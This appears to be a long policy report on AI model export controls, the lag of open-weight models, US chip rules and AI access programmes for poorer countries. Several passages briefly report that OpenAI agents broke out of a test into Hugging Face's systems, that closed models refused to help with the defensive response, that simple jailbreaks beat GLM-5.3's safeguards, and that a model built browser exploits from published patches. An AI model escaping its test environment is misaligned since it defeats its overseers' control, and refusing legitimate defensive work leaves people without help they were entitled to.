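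Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with programmes that raise few security concerns, such as internet infrastructure and specialised AI for farming or health care. These programmes would mainly require a leading state to spend money.

An international institution could buy monitored, hosted access to general-purpose models in bulk and pass it on to approved users, much as Gavi negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries. A leading state would have to let its companies supply the institution, accept limits on its own power to cut members off, and probably contribute money. Recipients would still be under foreign monitoring, though they might trust rules they had helped to write more than a promise from one government.

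Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would combine access with inspection, as the IAEA does. It would help countries get computing power and skills, set safety standards for frontier models, and eventually audit the data centres where companies train them. Under a linked agreement, only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

This would require much more of the United States and China than the nuclear regime did. The NPT's compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, but most of the data centres worth auditing are in the two leading AI states. Both would have to admit foreign auditors to some of their most valuable facilities. The United States would also have to sell chips under agreed rules instead of deciding freely who gets them.

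Other proposals rely on trade or joint development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one in which an international body would certify countries that met safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A leading state that joined would have to give up some foreign sales and let an outside body judge its regulation.

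The most demanding plans would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above a certain size. One plan sets the limit at 10²³ training operations and another at 10²⁴. Even the largest Chinese training runs are estimated to have exceeded both limits at least twentyfold. The United States and China would therefore have to stop their own companies from building the kind of models those companies already sell, and transfer that work to a laboratory that neither country controlled. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose would instead let companies continue training models above a threshold, subject to audits by national AI safety institutes, and would require governments to pause any project that the institutes judged too dangerous.

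## Whether withholding models preserves an advantage

Withholding a strong model preserves an advantage only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things. Researchers estimate how long that takes by comparing the release dates of closed and open-weight models that score similarly on tests.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177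 days behind.

Open-weight models trailed by only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, compared with 95 days at Kimi K3's release and 130 at DeepSeek-R1's. The gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The 64-day gap is a better guide than the later figures to how long withholding a model preserves an advantage, because that is how long nobody could download a model as good as Fable 5.1.

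The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the top open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AISI, reports a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lead has been shrinking on its tests.

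### Why the figures differ

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. AISI also tested it on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer gap as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

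Broader tests give shorter gaps. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months in general ability from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, in October 2025, was three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers train on public test questions, deliberately or not.

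Most comparisons also assume that the user can run the full model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites Mozilla figures that put the overall gap at 4.4 months. But the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, a gap of more than four months. Kimi K3's weights alone take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it. A criminal can instead rent access to the full model from a hosting company, but the company can see the requests.

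All these estimates date a closed model from its release, not from when its developer first had it working. Outsiders cannot test models they can't access, so the real lead is longer by an unknown amount. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, which excludes restricted ones such as Mythos Preview. If American companies withheld more of their best models, the gap on this measure could shrink while the real gap grew.

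The lag figures are most useful for judging what an attacker with no special access can download. They don't measure how far China is behind the United States, because Chinese developers keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship.

### What a lead is worth to defenders

Suppose that a flaw takes four months to patch, counting from the day a defender finds it to the day most users have installed the fix. Suppose also that attackers can find the same flaw as soon as an equally good open-weight model appears. Users are then exposed from that day until the patching is complete:

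| Defenders' lead | Exposure if they find the flaw on the first day | Exposure if they find it after three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 7 months |
| Three months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Seven months | None | None |

If patching a flaw takes four months, a three-month lead removes most of the danger from flaws that defenders find at once, and extending the lead to seven months removes only one more month of exposure. The longer lead is worth much more for flaws that take time to find. Defenders with a seven-month lead can patch everything they find in the first three months before attackers catch up, while a three-month lead shortens the exposure but is too short to finish any patches.

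Attackers may not need to wait for a model that can find the flaw. A published fix shows them where the flaw was, and exploiting a known flaw is easier than discovering one. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.3. Working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users, the model built working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. So the last part of those four months, when the fix is public but users do not have it, can be dangerous even while the lead lasts.

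Open-weight models are also cheap enough for attackers to try repeatedly. The testing company Vals ran models on simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. An OpenAI model available only to vetted customers achieved 81 per cent of the objectives at a cost of $17–46 per attempt, while an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent at $2–3 per attempt.

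#### Who got the head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models with hacking abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their tests. By their account, the lead lasted about four months. Lee and Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests it may have been longer, because that would put GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview was out.

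Defenders gain a lead only once they have the model. The American launch partners got Mythos Preview immediately, but ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, didn't get Mythos 5 until September, when anyone could already download GLM-5.3. ENISA still gained a stronger model than Mythos Preview, but most of the original lead was gone.

Companies that got early access seem to have used it to find more flaws. A study summarised by Mediafax compared 13 large American companies in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than the comparison predicted. The gain was about 40 per cent when they were compared with 26 large companies from outside China. The second figure is more reliable because those companies are more like the ones Anthropic chose. The study counts only disclosed flaws, so it cannot show how many users were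 protected in time.

### What withholding costs

A company can charge the most for a model while no competitor can match it. If rivals need three months to catch up and the government holds the model back for three months, the company loses that whole period. The June 2026 order did less damage than this because it lasted only 18 days and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

Advocates of guaranteed access worry more that customers will leave for good, but much of the evidence for this is about what customers plan to do. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies said they would use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year. The security company Hacktron has begun testing alternatives. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati,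 Jaiswal and Maini, cites the risk that a frontier model "gets export controlled" as one reason.

Some companies have already switched to open-weight models. Cybernews reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 per cent. The German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. The reported motive was cost, and Revolut's savings were large enough that it would probably have switched without any export order.

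The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Chinese models' share of the tokens companies used there rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The order had ended just before that week, but the rise had begun much earlier. Open-weight models already accounted for nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

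Token counts overstate how much business closed providers have lost, because people use cheap models for high-volume work. Closed providers received 96 per cent of spending on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That figure is now old, but it shows that shares of use and revenue can differ widely. Business Standard also reports that 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent open models, so many evidently use both.

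None of these figures isolates the effect of the June order. A better test would compare American and foreign customers' spending before and after the order. Both groups lost the models for those 18 days, but foreign customers have more reason to fear another cut-off, so a larger fall in their spending would suggest that the order had driven them away.

There is even less sign that allied countries are moving to domestic models. Of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August, eight were open-weight and seven of those were Chinese. These figures would not include a government's use of a model on its own computers, though.

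The influence a state loses by withholding models is harder to measure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American hosting company. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models to help it respond, but their safeguards made them refuse, @IT reports, so it used GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. No export control was involved, but a foreign defender under an export ban would face the same choice and might keep using the Chinese model afterwards.

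### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The United States also tries to slow Chinese developers by limiting their compute. It had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres, as Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close this loophole.

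Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from several other restricted countries, including Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of what chips can do. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* equates this to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Holland & Knight, linked data centres count as one, so splitting an order between them does not avoid the rule. An exporter is also presumed to know about Chinese customers if the data centre won't say who its customers are.

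An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so 750 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, a run as big as China's largest so far, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would take a little over two years. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips at one site for experiments and smaller models, but not enough to train a competitive flagship model in a reasonable time.

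The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because officials see a high risk that the chips will end up with prohibited users. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, except in deals between preapproved companies. WilmerHale questions whether existing law authorises every part of the rule, so a court could narrow it.

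#### Reported effects on Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, in November. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that better American safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model and that the chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which is built on a much smaller existing model.

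Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It normally makes a major release about every six months. According to a person who knows its operations, that gap could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. The company has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It is also looking for compute in Europe, but the data-centre rule applies there too.

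Most of these effects are still forecasts from anonymous sources. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The abandoned Indonesian deal is the clearest sign so far that the rule has changed a developer's behaviour.

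### Whether limiting compute works better

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would hurt some Chinese developers sooner than limiting rented compute would, because they use other models' answers in the later stages of training to improve intermediate releases. Compute limits would matter more for the long initial training of a new flagship model.

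Zhipu's delay fits the first half of that account, but the effect may not last, because a company can find another model to distil much more easily than it can find several thousand more chips. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's, according to The Business Times.

Earlier chip controls did not stop Chinese developers from building competitive models. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, a 2025 opinion article, notes that Zhipu released a competitive model about six months after the US government put it under its strictest chip sanctions. A year later Zhipu made GLM-5.3. The sanctions may still have slowed Zhipu. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in 2025 that chip shortages had made Kimi K2 slow for users and led DeepSeek to delay a model.

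The long-term effect depends partly on Huawei, whose chips Zhipu and DeepSeek are learning to use. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, the November rule will extend the American lead for a while and give China more reason to limit the effect of future rules like it.

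Limiting compute has one clear advantage over the June order because it targets companies training competing models. Nearly everyone who lost access to Fable 5 in June was only using it, so cutting them off did almost nothing to slow a rival. But the chip rule also affects bystanders. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Two of the five countries that now need licences, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

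### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States once allowed companies to sell strong encryption at home but tried to keep it from foreigners, so that its intelligence agencies could continue reading foreigners' messages. Until late 1996, the law classed encryption software as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market programs only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about a trillion, and computers of the time could try them all. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

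The weak version soon proved inadequate. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and two larger computers to break a message protected by Netscape's export encryption in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student in California, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

Foreigners could get strong encryption despite American export controls. PGP, a free American program released in 1991, quickly spread abroad over the internet. Its supporters later exported the source code as printed books, which was legal, and scanned the pages in Europe. A German company, Brokat, sold banks software that added strong encryption to American browsers whose built-in encryption was weak. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The American government gave up most of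 the controls in January 2000.

The US National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, including within the United States, because companies did not want to make two versions of a product. Much of the world's traffic stayed readable for several more years, but that included Americans' messages. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

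Cost is the main reason to expect a different result with AI than with encryption. One good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, and any personal computer could run it. Only a few companies can afford to develop a substitute for a frontier model. Once one of them publishes the weights, people can copy the model much as they copied the encryption program PGP, but many of them cannot afford the computers to run it at full strength.

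AI also keeps improving, whereas encryption did not need to. A foreign bank with 128-bit encryption in 1999 had all the protection it needed for decades, so the United States permanently lost its advantage. A country that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced with Fable 5.2. Withholding models can therefore repeatedly preserve an advantage for a few months, provided that American companies keep moving ahead and defenders use each interval.

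Officials in the 1990s also had no practical way to limit the hardware, because computers that could run strong encryption were already widespread. But very few companies make the chips that train frontier models, and Huawei makes far fewer of them than Nvidia. The November rule depends on that shortage, and it will become much less effective if Chinese developers learn to train their flagship models on Chinese chips.

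## What AI access programmes have been promised and given

The main AI access programmes for poorer countries have progressed slowly, mostly for reasons other than controls on models and chips. These programmes mainly offer training, data, ordinary computing power and money. The most ambitious UN proposal has not yet received a firm pledge.

A programme starts as a proposal and becomes a pledge when a named donor promises a definite sum. A government donor must then appropriate the money, which means authorising officials to spend it, before it can pay. Once the donor has paid, the programme can deliver computers or training, and people can start using them. Announcements often don't distinguish between the early stages, so it is easy to mistake a fundraising target for money already received.

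The table sets out the finances of six programmes. "Missing" means that the sponsors' announcements give no figure.

| Programme and sponsor | Target | Firm pledges | Money paid | What recipients get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI (proposed by the UN Secretary-General) | $3 billion | None announced | None; the fund does not exist yet | Nothing yet; skills, data and computing power are planned |
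| AI 10 Billion Initiative (African Development Bank and UN Development Programme) | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Missing | Missing | Studies of each country, then help preparing projects for investors |
| AI for Development (Britain, Canada and partners) | £80 million | £38 million from Britain; other shares missing | Missing | Research grants, university laboratories, policy advice |
| Current AI (French government, foundations and companies) | $2.5 billion over five years | $400 million at launch | Missing | Open data and tools |
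| AI for Development (United Arab Emirates) | $1 billion | $1 billion | Missing | Projects by Emirati companies, computing power, expertise |
| American AI Exports Program (US government) | No aid target | None, since it is not an aid programme | Missing | American AI products to buy, some with government-backed finance |

### The UN fund

A UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Member states then asked Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*. No government promised money in making this request. The tracker lists the first milestone as completed because Guterres submitted a report.

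That report, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 typically have unreliable internet and electricity, few trained people and no workable AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The report estimates that $1–3 billion could move a group of tier 0 countries to tier 1 over two to four years. A tier 1 country has basic computing power in its universities or government and is trying out AI in areas such as health and farming.

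Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, but the report also suggests less conventional sources, such as large technology companies donating 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. The report bases this idea on a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Airlines must collect the charge in countries that impose it, whereas technology companies could decline to donate. Even so, the charge has raised less in almost two decades than the AI fund's target.

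Another option is to issue bonds like those that finance the vaccine alliance Gavi. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, and Gavi gets the proceeds immediately. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. But they only bring forward money that governments have already promised, so a fund without pledges could not use them. Creditor governments could also cancel a country's debts if it spent an equivalent sum on AI. They would lose the repayments but would not need to find new cash.

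In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion, the top of the report's range. He said this was "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). He brought up the fund again on 23 November at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the closing declaration named no donors and made no firm financial commitments. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The declaration did urge governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

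The fund was still a proposal more than two years after the advisory body recommended it. Guterres, its main sponsor, leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His successor could take up the fund at one of three meetings in 2027: a UN dialogue on AI governance in May, a Swiss summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, lists these meetings in an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*.

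The record suggests that the obstacles are political as well as financial. Aid budgets are shrinking, but $3 billion is just over 1 per cent of the $258.7 billion in venture capital that AI attracted in 2025, according to a white paper reported by Gulf News. Governments and technology companies could raise that sum together, but none is obliged to contribute first.

Governments have been more willing to contribute institutions than money. By February, 14 countries had nominated institutions for a UN-backed network on AI training and cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the network had 27 centres in five regions by November. A government that nominates one of its own universities keeps control of it and can spend any extra money at home, so joining the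 network is much easier to defend to voters than paying into a fund.

### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. They hoped to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 and create up to 40 million jobs, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative*. The bank planned a ten-month roadshow to find partners.

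By October the two institutions said the initiative was moving "from launch into delivery", but iAfrica's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* shows that they were still inviting governments, development lenders, private investors and foundations to join. They now expected 25 million jobs, a lower figure that they did not explain in the announcement. Even for 25 million jobs, the initiative would provide only $400 per job, so nearly all the investment needed to create them would have to come from elsewhere.

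The initiative will begin in five countries and is due to reach 20 by the end of 2027. In each country, the partners will first study where AI could raise productivity. They will then find suitable projects, prepare them for financing, and finally bring governments and investors together to fund them.

The bank says the capital already exists but a shared priority is missing, according to allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative*. But according to the United Nations report, private investors stay away from the least prepared countries because the likely return is often too low for the risk. A shared priority would not change that, although grants or guarantees might.

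The obstacles are both money and weak local capacity. The initiative has announced no firm outside pledges, and the partners expect to spend the first two stages in each country developing projects that could attract funding. The plan does not require access to a restricted model.

Announced totals are a poor guide to actual funding. In early 2025, the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, twenty times the size of the UN's. The UN report mentions this fund just before warning that several announcements did not make clear where the money would come from.

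### The Emirati pledge and American exports

The United Arab Emirates made a firmer promise at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025, when it announced $1 billion for AI in Africa. Its government has ample money, so the initiative did not have to start by finding donors. TechnoMag's *UAE to Invest $1B to Expand African AI infrastructure* reports that recipients would get computing power, technical expertise and help forming international partnerships. The UAE would spend the money in phases over several years, according to Black Enterprise's *UAE Announces $1B Investment In Africa 'AI For Development Initiative'* (2025).

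The Abu Dhabi Exports Office runs the initiative with the UAE's aid agency. Its chairman, Mohamed Saif Al Suwaidi, said the initiative aimed to "empower UAE enterprises" to carry out projects in Africa, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *UAE launches $1bn initiative to advance digital infrastructure in Africa*. Much of the money would therefore go to Emirati companies, which avoids the complaint that aid ends up with foreign AI companies. African governments may still get useful services, but they may have less choice of supplier, and it is unclear from the announcement how much of the $1 billion they would have to repay.

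Ten months later there was little public sign of delivery. Gulf News reports that participants at a meeting in New York in September 2026 discussed how the UAE's computing power and capital "could" support AI development, including through the initiative. The lack of visible progress is weak evidence that the initiative has stalled, since large infrastructure projects often take more than a year to start. Security could become an obstacle, because the UAE relies on American chips that need export licences, and US officials might object to some uses or customers. There is no public evidence that this has held up a project in Africa.

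President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote "full-stack" packages, in which a group of American companies supplies chips, data centres, models, security and applications together. The government can help the chosen groups with diplomacy, loans, guarantees and feasibility studies, but it does not present the programme as aid. Companies must still obey export controls.

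The US government can hope to be repaid, and using existing lenders such as the Export-Import Bank avoids some of the delays of setting up a new aid fund. But a loan only spreads the cost of a purchase over time, so it would suit a government or telecommunications company with a reliable income much better than a rural clinic that could never afford the bill. The US government judges the programme by whether American technology wins customers, so the programme could succeed without adding any users in the poorest countries.

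### AI for Development and Current AI

Britain and Canada's AI for Development programme is much smaller but has made more progress. Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in poorer countries, began the programme's African work with Sweden in 2020. At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, Britain promised £38 million towards an £80 million expansion with Canada and other partners. The money was for AI laboratories at African universities, help with regulation, cheaper computing power and work on African languages.

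The United Nations report cites the programme as an example of work that states and development banks were already funding. The programme could use an established agency experienced in choosing and supervising research grants, whereas the UN fund still needs an administrator, a steering committee and rules for choosing projects. Two governments can also agree on a programme more quickly than the UN's 193 member states can.

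The programme is limited by its funding of £80 million (roughly $100 million), which is about a thirtieth of what Guterres wants. British aid cuts could reduce any further support, and a laboratory that depends on grants may lose its staff when the grants end.

Current AI launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce. It aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for AI in the public interest, such as open data sets and tools that anyone can inspect. Its starting funds covered 16 per cent of that target, but it planned to raise the rest later, so the gap alone does not mean that the programme has stalled.

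Current AI funds open tools that anyone can use, so not all of its money would go directly to poorer countries. This makes the programme hard to compare with the others. A good Swahili data set could be more useful to a Tanzanian developer than a small grant, even if a university in Paris received the money to produce it.

### What $3 billion would buy

A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, so the UN's $3 billion would buy 12.5 million one-year subscriptions. These would cover about 2 per cent of the more than 600 million people who live in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. If the money had to last four years, the longest period in the UN report, it would cover 3.1 million people at a time, or about one in 200.

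A donor buying millions of accounts could demand a discount. At $5 a month each, $3 billion would cover 50 million people for a year, about 8 per cent of the total. People without an internet connection would gain nothing. Many of those with a phone and a connection could already use a free version of the same product, so for them the donor would be paying only for higher limits and better models.

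Participants in Bridgetown proposed that countries in the same region share pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, according to Xinhua. If renting an advanced chip costs $2 an hour, a third of the fund, $1 billion, would pay for 500 million hours, enough to keep about 14,000 chips running for four years. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small island states. Split equally, the chips would come to about 155 for each country.

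Five hundred million processor hours would not be enough to train a frontier model. But the Swiss team used only a little over 10 million to train Apertus, its open multilingual model, so the hours would cover nearly fifty projects of that size, or a much larger number of smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model to answer farmers' questions in a local language.

Another $1 billion could train 500,000 engineers, officials and teachers, at an assumed cost of $2,000 per person. That total is about 5,400 people in each of the 92 countries, and a hundred times the number of training places China has pledged. The last $1 billion would go to data, internet connections and electricity.

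These estimates depend heavily on the assumed prices, but they suggest that $3 billion is far too little to buy everyone in low-income countries a subscription and enough to give many countries a modest technical base. Unlike a subscription, some of the benefits of a technical base would last after the donor stopped paying, because engineers keep most of what they learn. Their country would lose those skills, however, if they left for better-paid jobs abroad.

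### The tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

Google and its partner Fab AI tested hosted access in schools in Sierra Leone in late 2025. Students used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads them through a problem instead of just giving the answer. Ghahramani (2026) says in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the trial involved 1,763 junior secondary students at 12 schools and had the education ministry's support.

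*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, describes a trial covering 48 mathematics classes. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 24 classes were in the treatment group and 24 in the control group. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, up to a total of 12 hours. About 69 per cent of students engaged with the tool.

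Mathematics scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more in the classes assigned to Gemini, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The comparison includes students who were assigned to the tool but did not use it, so it realistically estimates what a school would gain by offering it. Stronger students gained most, so the tool may have widened differences within classes.

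Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain of 0.258 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students there normally improve by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year, which is why the gain sounds larger when expressed in years. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress in a country where students normally learn faster.

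The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. But Google was testing its own product, and the trial lasted only eight weeks. The registry lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in a balanced panel, apparently those with results from both the beginning and the end. A result this large would have been fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.029), though with 48 classes the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

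The trial is good evidence that students in a poor country can benefit from AI designed for rich countries, but it tested more than access. Teachers ran the lessons, the ministry helped make them possible, and the schools needed working computers, power and an internet connection. A donor who paid only for Gemini accounts would have no reason to expect the same result in a school without this support and equipment. The donor would also need to compare costs before choosing AI over textbooks or more teachers.

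### What access requires

Secondary schools in Sierra Leone teach in English, the language in which chatbots usually perform best, so results could be worse elsewhere. Gulf News cites a Gates Foundation report that found leading speech-recognition systems got less than 6 per cent of words wrong in English but more than 60 per cent in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. At that error rate, a free voice assistant would be almost useless to a Yoruba-speaking farmer who could not read.

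In November 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported substantial gaps in performance for many underrepresented languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel also found that users can sometimes get round a model's safety protections more easily in languages with little training data. Some countries given cheap access to the same model Americans use could therefore find it less useful and less safe in their own languages.

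The panel recommends that countries work with native speakers to build their own tests. A ministry could then check whether a medical chatbot gives sensible advice in the local language before putting it in clinics. Such a test costs far less than a new model, and the ministry could reuse it whenever a provider released an update.

According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the brief also concludes that frontier models are not the only way to build AI capacity. Countries can use existing services, adapt open-weight models or build their own systems for particular tasks. They can make language models at modest cost by combining open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel thinks data is the most valuable of these to reuse, although it currently attracts the least investment.

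That finding is a reason to question programmes that spend mainly on chips or subscriptions. A collection of recorded Yoruba speech can improve many models for years, but perhaps no single AI company would pay for it if competitors could use it too. Public money would be more useful for funding such collections than for buying accounts that a company might give away to win customers.

Countries with weak local capacity should still be given access to AI, because people learn to run AI projects partly by running them, and a country cannot test a model it has no access to. Funders should pay for staff, data and access together. Discussing the panel's first report in July, Gill made a related point that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist" (the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*).

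### Whether any programme needed a restricted model

None of the five access programmes in the table needed a model that a government was withholding. The UN fund would pay for skills, data and basic computing power. Britain and Canada fund research, and Current AI deliberately supports open technology. The African Development Bank and the UAE plan projects in fields such as farming, health and education, and companies already sell suitable models for these. The successful tutor in the Sierra Leone trial ran on a public model that is now at least a year old, since the trial finished collecting data in December 2025.

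The American AI Exports Program is the most likely of the six to involve restricted technology, because its packages include advanced chips and models. But a buyer could leave out the most sensitive models and still get a useful system.

Cyber defence is the clearest exception. The UN panel says countries can avoid many of AI's risks by choosing narrower systems, but somebody with a much stronger model can still attack a country that uses only a simple farming app. That country's defenders might then want the restricted tools that Anthropic and OpenAI give to approved partners.

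Gill told reporters before the Bridgetown summit that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks, while low-income countries had six, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Access to the best hacking model would help those six teams, but most of the poorest countries would have to hire and train a team before it made any difference.
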